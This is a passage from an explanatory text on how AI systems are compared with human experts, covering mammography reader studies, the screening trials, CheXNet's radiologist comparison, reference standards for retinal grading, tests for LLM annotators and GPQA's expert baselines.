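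Most human baselines for language models need no gap between sessions, because each person answers each question once. The model can answer the same question many times, as long as each attempt starts without a record of the earlier ones. Random order is still useful for people, who tire, and for a model that answers several questions in one conversation.

The gap matters when researchers measure how much an AI helps people by having them do the same tasks with and without it. Four weeks may be too short, though. Mammograms look much alike, but someone who solves a hard problem may remember the solution for years. A safer design randomly assigns each person some questions to answer with the AI and different ones to answer without it. Across all participants, both conditions can then cover the same questions without anyone seeing one twice.

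## Two mammography systems against 101 and 552 readers

Two studies of mammography AI had so many readers that the choice of readers hardly affected the result. Both still left much unresolved because of the cases they used and what they compared the AI with.

Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography*, pooled nine earlier reader studies and ran a commercial program, Transpara, on the same mammograms, so no radiologist had to read anything new. The pooled data covered 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, and 28,296 readings by 101 radiologists. On average, each radiologist had read about 280 examinations and each examination had about 11 readers, so the data resemble a hybrid design.

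The program's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.055, which includes zero, so the study did not show that the program was better. The researchers hypothesized that the program was no worse than the radiologists, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.05, and the data support that.

### How a non-inferiority test works

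In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes that the AI and the readers are equally good and checks whether the data make that implausible. In a non-inferiority test, the researcher assumes that the AI is worse by at least the margin, and can call it non-inferior only if the data make that assumption implausible. In practice, this means that the confidence interval must exclude any shortfall as large as the margin. Here the interval allows a shortfall of at most 0.003, far less than the margin of 0.05.

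The starting assumption determines who benefits from a weak study. A developer who tests a program on 20 mammograms will probably find no significant difference from radiologists, even if the program is mediocre. If that counted as proof that the two were equally good, developers would do best by running the cheapest study. In a non-inferiority test, a study that small produces a very wide confidence interval that will probably extend beyond the margin, so the developer can't claim non-inferiority.

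The choice of margin is a judgment, and 0.05 is more generous than it sounds. In the equal-width binormal model, a radiologist with an AUC of 0.814 finds 49% of cancers at a false-positive rate of 10%. A program with an AUC of 0.764, right at the margin, would find 40%, which few patients would consider "no worse". The program in Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues' study would have passed even with a margin of 0.005.

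Non-inferiority is also one-sided. To show that two readers are *equivalent*, a study has to rule out important differences in both directions. This study did not show equivalence by that standard, because the top of the interval, 0.055, is slightly above the 0.05 margin, so the program might be better by more than the margin.

### 552 readers and 70 cancers

Chen, Taib and Darker (2023), in *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, used tests that British mammogram readers already take. In the quality-assurance scheme PERFORMS, readers in the national screening program judge sets of 60 difficult examinations. The study had 552 readers for two of these sets: 315 radiologists, 206 specially trained radiographers and 31 breast clinicians. According to RSNA, they made up 68% of the program's readers.

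The AI, Lunit's Insight MMG, read the same 120 examinations. The researchers scored each breast separately, which gave 70 breasts with cancer and 170 without. The AI's AUC was 0.93 and the readers' average was 0.88, but the difference was not significant (P = .15).

A lead of 5 points over 552 people looks decisive. But the number of readers affects only how precisely the study measures the human average. If individual AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05, which is a guess, the luck of drawing these 552 readers adds only about 0.05/√552, or 0.002, to the standard error. The AI has a single score, and its precision depends entirely on the cases. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUC of $A$, with $n_1$ diseased and $n_0$ healthy cases, is

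$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For the AI this gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.07 + 0.29 + 5.30}{70 \times 170}} = 0.022$$

So even if the human average were known exactly, the AI's score would be uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the last term, which grows with the number of healthy breasts. Dividing by $n_0$ cancels that growth, so what remains depends on the 70 cancers. Even with unlimited healthy breasts, the standard error would fall only to 0.021.

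The reported p-value implies a larger standard error for the difference, about 0.035. The same formula gives that figure if the AI is compared with a single reader who has an AUC of 0.88 and judged different mammograms. An MRMC analysis would take into account that everybody judged the same breasts, and that averaging 552 readers removes most of the chance variation between individual readers. With the correlations from the study of nine radiologists and an older detection program, the standard error would be about 0.022 and the p-value about 0.02. Those correlations may not apply here, but P = .15 could well understate the evidence for a difference in AUC.

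The difference in AUC may not mean much here. PERFORMS readers use a scale from 1 to 5 while the AI's scores run from 0 to 100, and a coarse scale can lower people's AUC by 0.01 or 0.02. The AI's lead almost disappears at the thresholds people actually used. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity. The AI had 91% sensitivity when its threshold was set to match the readers' specificity, and 77% specificity when it was set to match their sensitivity.

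At the threshold the developer recommends, which hospitals would presumably use, the AI was more specific than the readers (89% against 76%, P = .003) but less sensitive (84% against 90%, P = .34). The difference in sensitivity was not significant, but the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 points worse to 6 points better. The study therefore can't quite rule out that the AI misses 18 more of every 100 cancers than the readers do, which would be unacceptable.

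Chen and colleagues designed their study around an odds ratio of 3.5, which they call a medium-sized effect. If readers miss 10% of cancers, that would mean an AI that misses 28%. They acknowledge that the test sets were too small to demonstrate equivalence, but still conclude that the AI's performance was comparable with the average reader's.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, tested Lunit's program on more cases, using ten PERFORMS sets with 318 malignant breasts and 882 others. The AUCs were 0.942 for the AI and 0.878 for the 1,258 readers. The AI's lead had barely grown, from 0.05 to 0.064, but with more cases the difference was significant this time (p < 0.01). The study is not a fully independent replication, because the ten consecutive sets appear to include the earlier two. Lunit funded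 the study but had no part in producing it.

Taib and colleagues also checked whether readers had marked the right spot. When they took location into account, the AI's AUC fell to 0.929 and the readers' to 0.851, so the AI's lead widened. In the study of nine radiologists, accounting for location had put the older program at a disadvantage. Lunit's program still made some location errors. In one breast with cancer, it scored the tumor below the threshold for recall and gave a higher score to a spot behind the nipple that few or no readers had marked.

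The larger study also shows that a threshold matched to readers on some test sets can be wrong for others. To match the readers' average sensitivity, the AI needed a threshold of about 3 on the first two sets and 10.5 on the ten sets. Researchers can find the matching threshold only after they know the answers, so a result at that threshold is useful for comparing ability but does not predict how the product will perform in a hospital.

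### Which people to compare with

Both studies compare the AI with the average reader. That comparison is suited to judging whether performance on cases like these would suffer if the AI replaced a reader picked at random. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues can conclude that it would not, within their margin. But an AI can beat the average reader and still do worse than a large minority of the profession.

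That is why they also reported that the program outscored 62 of the 101 readers (61.4%). This supports the claim that the program ranked somewhat above the middle of the group. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because the program had only one AUC in each of the nine data sets, so the 101 comparisons are not independent.

The other 39 radiologists scored at least as high as the AI system. The top score in a large group is partly due to luck, so a researcher who wants to know whether an AI beats the best reader could choose that reader on one set of cases and compare the two on another. The best reader matters when a hospital could send difficult cases to that person, but a national screening program can't rely on one person to read millions of mammograms.

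In Britain and much of Europe, two people read each mammogram, so an AI that equals the average reader could be a reasonable candidate to replace one of them but inadequate to replace both. *Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand and Baltzer, 2023) discusses a 2021 review by Freeman and colleagues, which found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than the single radiologist who had originally read the mammograms. All 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two.

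### From the test set to the clinic

Freeman's result is much worse for AI than the results of either large reader study, and it comes from a different kind of data. In a reader study, radiologists judge mammograms for research, whereas in a historical cohort, researchers run the AI on old screening mammograms and compare its output with the decisions radiologists made at the time as part of those patients' care.

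Yoon and colleagues pooled six reader studies and seven historical cohorts in a meta-analysis. The reader studies had between 3 and 14 readers each, and in one of them the three readers labeled as radiologists were a radiologist and two technologists. Three of the historical cohorts used a later version of Transpara, and one included Lunit's program.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
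| Reader studies: radiologists | 72.4% | 81.6% | 0.81 |
| Reader studies: AI | 80.8% | 76.9% | 0.87 |
| Historical cohorts: radiologists | 72.6% | 96.4% | 0.96 |
| Historical cohorts: AI | 75.8% | 95.6% | 0.89 |

In the reader studies, the AI's lead in AUC was significant (P = .002). In the historical cohorts, the radiologists had a slightly larger lead of 0.07, but it was not significant (P = .152). Yoon and colleagues interpret this as showing that AI is on par with radiologists. The data don't establish that, because the interval runs from no difference to a lead of 0.14 for the radiologists. The AI would have failed a non-inferiority test with the margin of 0.05 that Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues used.

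The 0.96 is also uncertain. Routine screening mostly yields yes-or-no decisions, so the AUC comes from a curve fitted through one point per cohort. In the equal-width binormal model, the pooled sensitivity and specificity in the table correspond to an AUC of 0.96 for both the radiologists and the AI. The same calculation for the reader studies gives 0.85 for the radiologists and 0.87 for the AI. By this calculation, the AI was slightly ahead of the radiologists in the reader studies and level with them in routine screening.

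The radiologists did much better on the historical mammograms. Some of the improvement must come from easier cases, since ordinary screening includes many plainly normal mammograms and the AI's specificity rose too. But radiologists can also tell when they are being tested, which may have affected their performance but not the AI's.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared radiologists' recall decisions in the laboratory with their original decisions on the same mammograms in the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists each reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They did significantly better in the clinic (P = .035) and differed less from one another there (P < .01).

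So a laboratory test can make readers look both worse and more varied in skill than they are. Missing information may be part of the reason. Neither the readers nor the AI in Taib and colleagues' study saw a woman's earlier mammograms, which handicaps only the readers if the AI never uses earlier images. A lead of 0.026 or 0.05 in a reader study could easily be smaller than this laboratory effect.

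Gur and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding by Evans and colleagues that radiologists miss more cancers during normal work than in a test. Radiologists who expect few cancers miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms, and Gur and colleagues judged sensitivity and specificity together.

### Why old records favor the radiologists

Historical cohorts have a bias in the opposite direction, called verification bias, because the radiologists' recall decisions determined which women got a biopsy. If the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists sent home, nobody investigates, and the AI gets credit only if her cancer is found before the follow-up ends. If it is found later, the AI's correct answer counts as a false alarm.

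*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers in the Region of Southern Denmark. About 73% of the cancers were screen-detected, and the rest were interval cancers, which screening missed and which appeared within 24 months. The researchers compared the AI with the first of the two readers, after setting the AI's threshold to match the first readers' average specificity.

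| | First readers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers flagged | 1,252 | 1,156 |
| Interval cancers flagged | 39 | 117 |
| All cancers flagged | 1,291 | 1,273 |

The AI and the radiologists detected almost the same number of cancers, but not all the same ones. The AI detected fewer of the cancers found through the radiologists' decisions, but three times as many of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. A cohort with a shorter follow-up would include fewer interval cancers, so the same AI would look worse. The pattern also suggests that a radiologist and an AI would work well together, since each finds cancers that the other misses.

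AI did better than radiologists in at least one cohort. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* found that, among Asian women, a standalone AI had about the same sensitivity as the radiologists and a higher specificity and AUC. A single pooled figure for "AI" hides differences between studies in population, product and threshold.

Researchers can remove most of the verification bias by also further examining the women the AI flags. Taib and colleagues report that a prospective study in Sweden did this with Lunit's program. The program flagged 19 women whom two human readers had cleared, and biopsies confirmed cancer in all 19. That is strong evidence that the AI can find cancers that a pair of readers misses. Comparing overall performance would also require counts of false alarms and of cancers that only the readers found.

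### What the screening trials compare

The best prospective evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, radiologists still read every mammogram. The AI sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and it helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that, in the trial's earlier results, screening with AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives.

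Detecting more cancers does not by itself show that screening has improved, because some of those cancers might never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening misses. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly met the preset non-inferiority margin of 20% (a ratio of 1.20), but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

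Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Based on the reported rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the value of that gain to patients depends on how many of those cancers would have become dangerous.

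MASAI shows whether radiologists with this AI can safely do the work of double reading in less time, which is what a screening program has to decide. It doesn't show whether the AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist. An AI that was worse than every radiologist in Sweden at difficult cases could still do well in such a trial if it reliably recognized the easy ones.

A still larger trial, EDITH, started in England on November 23, 2026. It is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Two radiologists currently read each mammogram in England, and at least one will still do so during the trial, Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* for the Xinhua news agency. If the trial succeeds, one radiologist may be enough for some mammograms.

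## CheXNet and retinal photographs: when experts disagree on the right answer

In the mammography studies, a biopsy or a later diagnosis settled which women had cancer. Many tests have no such outside check, so researchers use expert opinion as the reference standard. Disagreement among the experts then affects both the human baseline and the answer key used to score everyone.

In a well-known early case, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that a neural network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practicing radiologists. Kubota (2017) announced the result for Stanford in similar terms, under the title *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*.

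### Four radiologists and no outside truth

Four Stanford radiologists, with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, labeled 420 frontal chest X-rays. They saw no patient history, earlier images or side views. Pneumonia can look like several other conditions on an X-ray, and doctors normally diagnose it partly from symptoms such as fever and cough. The study did not check the labels against any other evidence about the patients, so the radiologists' opinions were the only standard for a correct answer.

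In the first version of the paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and the points for all four lay below CheXNet's ROC curve. In the final version they used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The Stanford ML Group's project page lists an F1 of 0.435 (95% interval 0.387 to 0.481) for CheXNet and an average of 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442) for the radiologists. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, higher than CheXNet, so the other three averaged about 0.37.

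With no outside truth, these scores measure agreement. If two radiologists label the same X-rays, it makes no difference to F1 which of them counts as correct, because one's false positives are the other's false negatives. Each radiologist's score was the mean of four F1 scores, three against colleagues and one against CheXNet's own labels. If $a$ is the average F1 between two radiologists, then

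$$\frac{3a + 0.435}{4} = 0.387, \qquad a = 0.371$$

The radiologists' average F1 against one another was about 0.37, while CheXNet's average against them was 0.435. Counting CheXNet as a fifth reader raised the radiologists' average and made CheXNet's lead look smaller.

A model can agree with radiologists better than they agree with each other without being better at finding pneumonia. CheXNet learned from almost 100,000 X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. Many radiologists presumably wrote those reports, so the model may have learned something like an average opinion, without any one person's quirks. Agreement also depends on each reader's threshold for flagging an X-ray. If one radiologist flags 40 X-rays and a colleague with a lower threshold flags those 40 and 80 others, their F1 is only 0.5, even though they may rank the X-rays identically.

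Rajpurkar and colleagues tested the lead with a bootstrap that resampled the X-rays. They estimated it at 0.051, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.084, which excludes zero. But every resample kept the same four radiologists, so the analysis treats them as fixed readers.

A rough calculation can treat the four radiologists as a sample of radiologists in general. One scored 0.442 and the average was 0.387, so the standard deviation among the four is at least 0.037 and the standard error is at least 0.018. With 3 degrees of freedom, the interval for the lead is then at least as wide as −0.007 to 0.109. This ignores chance variation in which X-rays were in the test, and the dependence of the four scores on one another.

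The data support the claim that, on X-rays like these, CheXNet agreed with these four radiologists somewhat better than they agreed with each other, but not that it beat the best of the four or radiologists in general. The data also can't show who was right about pneumonia.

The same group improved the design a year later. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) compared a successor model, CheXNeXt, with nine radiologists, three of them residents. A separate panel of three chest specialists set the reference standard. For pneumonia, the AUC was 0.851 for the model and 0.823 for the radiologists. The interval for the difference, adjusted for testing 14 conditions, ran from −0.087 to 0.125. This is no evidence that the model was better, and the interval is far too wide to show that the two were equal. The model was significantly better on one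 condition and worse on three.

A separate panel still gives only an opinion about the image. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues tested pneumonia software against a diagnosis based on several kinds of evidence, because radiologists' diagnoses may be wrong.

### Scoring people against a panel they sit on

Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and their majority vote is the reference standard. If all three toss coins, each will match the vote 75% of the time, because a rater is outvoted only when both of the others give the opposite answer. An AI that tosses a coin will match it 50% of the time, so the raters will seem 25 percentage points more accurate even though they are also guessing.

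The same thing happens with competent raters. In the table, "80% accurate" means that a rater or AI gives the true answer 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the others.

| | Match with the vote of all three | Average match with each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater tossing a coin | 75% | 50% |
| AI tossing a coin, same panel | 50% | 50% |
| Rater who is 80% accurate | 84% | 68% |
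| AI that is 80% accurate, same panel | 74% | 68% |

Each rater's own vote helps decide the right answer, which gives the rater a 10-point lead over an equally accurate AI. Leave-one-out scoring removes this advantage. The researcher sets one rater aside, scores that rater and the AI against the remaining two, and repeats this for each rater. CheXNet's first analysis did this with four raters, scoring each one and the AI against the other three.

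Leaving each person's own answers out of the reference standard they are scored against makes the comparison with the AI fair, but the reference standard can still be wrong. A person and an AI that are each right 80% of the time both score 68%, because the raters they are compared with also make mistakes. If the raters trained together and share some mistakes, each person will match the others better than an equally accurate AI would.

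### Voting or discussing

Majority voting is the simplest way to turn several opinions into one answer. Each expert answers alone, and the most common answer wins. This works well when experts make errors at random, but badly when most of them overlook the same sign. If each of three experts has an 80% chance of noticing a sign, a majority will notice it 90% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, a majority will notice it only 35% of the time, less often than a single expert would.

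In adjudication, the experts also discuss the cases on which they disagree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on photographs of the retina in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, the most advanced form. They then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

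When the same three graders discussed their disagreements, they changed the majority grade of 113 photographs, raising the severity in 97 of them. By consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), including 22 graded as showing no disease.

Krause and colleagues also had three ophthalmologists from outside the panel grade the photographs. The table compares all the grades with the adjudicated consensus. Sensitivity and specificity are for moderate or worse disease, and weighted kappa measures agreement on the full scale.

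| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74–82% | 99% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88% | 99% | 0.91 |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 75–76% | 98–99% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 84% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Model | 97% | 92% | 0.84 |

The specialists helped set the standard, so their scores are probably a little too high. Even so, each missed at least 18% of the cases the group later agreed on.

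The choice of truth also changed how good the model looked, and which improvements to it seemed worthwhile. These are the AUCs for moderate or worse disease:

| | Scored against the specialists' vote | Scored against their consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The last round of improvements raised the AUC by 0.008 when measured against the vote and by 0.026 against the consensus, so a developer who relied on the vote might have thought the improvements were hardly worth making.

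There are good reasons to trust the consensus more than the ophthalmologists' vote. A specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the two differed. The most common cause, in 36% of them, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is easy to overlook. Another 20% involved artifacts such as dust on the lens, which discussion helped to identify because the same speck appeared in many photographs.

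But some of the difference comes from definitions. The specialists found gray areas in the official scale and agreed on more precise boundaries between grades as they went along. The ophthalmologists took no part in those discussions, so some of their "errors" may only reflect different boundaries. Krause and colleagues had tuned the model on 3,737 other photographs graded under the same protocol, so it could have learned the panel's conventions. The comparison may therefore favor the model somewhat.

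Consensus does not prove accuracy either. RSNA reports that in a Google study of chest X-rays, adjudication raised agreement among the experts from 41% to almost 97%. A rise is expected when experts discuss cases until they agree, and one persuasive specialist can win over two others who were right. As a next step, Krause and colleagues suggest having a second panel adjudicate the same cases separately, which would show how much a consensus depends on who took part.

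### Weighting raters by their reliability

Experts don't always have time to discuss cases, and a plain vote treats a careless rater and a careful one alike. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a remedy in 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. For yes-or-no questions it works like this:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity against that guess, and the share of positive cases.
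3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each case is positive, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities as the guess, until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method finds that rater A has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, that B and C have 70%, and that half of all cases are positive. On one case A says yes, while B and C say no. The odds that the case is positive are

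$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.30}{0.70} = 3.5$$

or a probability of 78%. The majority says no, but the model sides with A. It also leaves a probability instead of a verdict, so a researcher can carry the remaining doubt about this case into the AI's score.

The method's weak point is its assumption that, for any given true answer, raters make their mistakes independently. If B and C learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher, they will keep agreeing, and the method may rate them as reliable and A as unreliable. Olayinka's study of breast-cancer pathology, discussed earlier, cites research showing that models of this type can overstate accuracy when their assumptions fail. It also cites a study in which the measured accuracy of a pathology AI depended heavily on who sat on the reference panel.

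### Keeping all the answers

Another option is to keep every rater's answer. If six of ten raters call a chatbot's reply harmful, a majority vote records "harmful" and discards the split. With all ten answers, a researcher can measure how often the AI matches a randomly chosen rater. On this item, the AI scores 60% if it says "harmful" and 40% if it says "not harmful". No answer can score above 60%, so a low score may reflect the raters' disagreement as much as the quality of the AI. If the AI gives a probability that the reply is harmful, the researcher can compare it directly with the 60% of raters who said so.

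Whether to do this depends on what the disagreement means. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) separate studies that need one target per item from studies of the variety of opinion itself. Studies of offensiveness may belong to the second group. Studies of retinal photographs seem to belong to the first, since the patient either has the disease or does not, and a 2–1 split among specialists is mostly a sign that someone made a mistake.

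### Agreement is not accuracy

Studies without an outside truth often report *kappa*, which adjusts agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each rater says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The adjustment for chance can be large. In Olayinka's study, the AI and the unaided pathologists agreed 55% of the time, but the pathologists marked a nucleus at about 84% of the spots and the AI at about 52%, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 52%. Kappa is therefore only about 0.06. The AI and the pathologists agreed at 87% of the spots that the AI had marked and at 19% of the others.

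An average can also hide how unstable the human answers are. When the same pathologists labeled the same spots again with suggestions from a different algorithm, their agreement with the AI was again 55%. But in 20% of the pairs of readings, the pathologist switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. The 515 switches in one direction and 503 in the other almost canceled out. The session with suggestions always came second, so the data can't show how many switches the suggestions caused.

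Even a high kappa gives little information about the kinds of mistakes a rater makes. Krause and colleagues used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Their model and one of the ophthalmologists both scored 0.84 against the consensus. Of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease, the model missed 6 and the ophthalmologist missed about 52. The model also raised 123 false alarms, compared with about 14 for the ophthalmologist. The ophthalmologist was correct more often overall (96% to 93%), but the model could still be the better choice for a screening program that aims to miss as little disease as possible.

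A low kappa can show that experts are too inconsistent to serve as a reference standard, but a high kappa doesn't show that they are correct, because two raters can agree when both have overlooked the same sign.

### Can a model replace one of the raters?

Developers now often use language models instead of human annotators to label data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test, based on leave-one-out scoring, for deciding when this is justified. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, with a minimum of 30 for its standard version.

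1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, check whether the model or that annotator is closer to the answers of the others. A tie counts as a success for both.
2. Calculate each side's success rate over all the items.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
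4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is than a person, and it can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer to the other annotators 10 times, the expert is closer 15 times, and they tie 75 times. Counting ties as successes for both, the success rates are 85% for the model and 90% for the expert, and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points. The model wins with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.002) but not with 0.1 (p = 0.16).

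A model can therefore pass even if it agrees with the panel less than the experts do, and the suggested allowance is largest for the best annotators. Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models. All four failed on nearly every data set when it was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. A pass means that the model is good enough for its price. To claim that a model outperforms people, they recommend using known correct answers and an allowance of zero.

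The choice of annotators matters just as much. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a model look good by recruiting weak annotators, and ask researchers to report how well their annotators agree. The test's results also generalize much more convincingly to new items than to new people, since a model compared with three annotators passes by beating two of them.

Passing doesn't always require much discernment either. In one of the data sets, people rated summaries for factual consistency and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed on this measure, apparently because it also gave the top score very often. The stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time.

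The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. The newer AltRA-Test does not. For each item, it draws three human labels at random, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three labels falls. The model passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04.

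Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets and found that about 100 items were often enough. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. That rose to 95 when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, but picking the best of several attempts on the same items makes passing by luck more likely. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1, because the trio's agreement was already so low that it had little room to fall.

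One data set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing was associated with accuracy. The average person was right 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is encouraging, but people rarely misidentify such photographs. On harder questions, people and models might share a bias, and a model could then pass by repeating people's mistakes.

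## GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test: experts answering benchmark questions

Benchmark builders sometimes take their human baseline from the experts who checked the questions. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got its best-known human scores this way. Those scores are hard to interpret, particularly on the subset that AI developers usually report.

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in 2023. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The experts who checked them had PhDs in the relevant field or were working towards one. Each question went through the same steps:

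1. An expert wrote it.
2. A second expert in the field tried to answer it and commented, and the writer could then revise it.
3. A third expert in the field tried to answer it.
4. Three skilled people from outside the field tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

Pay averaged nearly $100 an hour, and the whole collection cost about $120,000. The non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and averaged more than half an hour per question. They got 34% right, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

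### Why GPQA has two expert scores

The experts who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. Rein and colleagues read all their comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

$$65\% + 0.25 \times 35\% \approx 74\%$$

The correction makes sense for judging the questions. An expert may disagree with the question writer because the question is flawed or because the expert made a mistake, and a mistake the expert admits is not evidence against the question. The corrected figure of 74% is therefore a rough estimate of the share of questions with a clear right answer.

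The raw 65% is the better figure to compare with a model's score. Adjusting it for mistakes that experts recognized afterwards makes the baseline unfair, because slips are part of human performance and a model gets no credit for identifying its errors after answering.

Even the 65% may be too low, because it counts experts as wrong when they disagree with an incorrect answer key. If the key were wrong on 10% of the questions and the experts never chose those wrong answers, their accuracy on the other 90% would be 72%. The second expert also saw each question before its revision, so some of the human answers are to drafts that no model was tested on.

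### How the Diamond subset was chosen

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three non-experts also had to get it wrong.

These rules largely fix the human scores on the subset in advance. The non-experts can't score above 33%, because at most one of the three was right on each question, and the experts can't score below 50%, because at least one of the two was.

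LabIndex, an online index of AI research, lists the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. That matches 322 correct answers out of 396, with two experts answering each question. If that is the count, both experts were right on 124 questions and only one on the other 74. If Rein and colleagues had kept only those 124 questions, the experts' accuracy would have been 100% with the same answers.

New experts would not do as well as the ones whose answers decided the selection. Suppose that half of the original questions are ones that 90% of experts get right, and that the other half are ones that 40% get right. The average is 65%. The chance that two experts both succeed is 0.81 for an easier question and 0.16 for a harder one, so the easier ones dominate the selected set. A new expert would score

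$$\frac{0.81 \times 0.9 + 0.16 \times 0.4}{0.81 + 0.16} = 82\%$$

on the questions where the first two scored 100%. The selection really does make the set easier for experts, by 17 points in this example, but the other 18 points of the original experts' improvement are luck. The rule about non-experts presumably works in the opposite direction by removing easy questions.

The remedy is to test people whose answers played no part in selecting the questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) did this, and reported that the company's model o1 had surpassed experts with PhDs recruited to answer the Diamond questions. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives these experts' score as just under 70%, well below the original experts' 81%. One would expect a lower score from people whose answers did not affect the selection,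 but OpenAI's recruits may also have been less expert or less motivated. The announcement does not give the number of recruits, how the company found them or how long they had.

GPQA therefore has four expert scores:

| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | The experts who checked the questions | All the questions collected |
| 74% | The same people, with admitted mistakes forgiven | All the questions collected |
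| 81% | The same people | Diamond, chosen partly by their answers |
| Just under 70% | OpenAI's recruits | Diamond |

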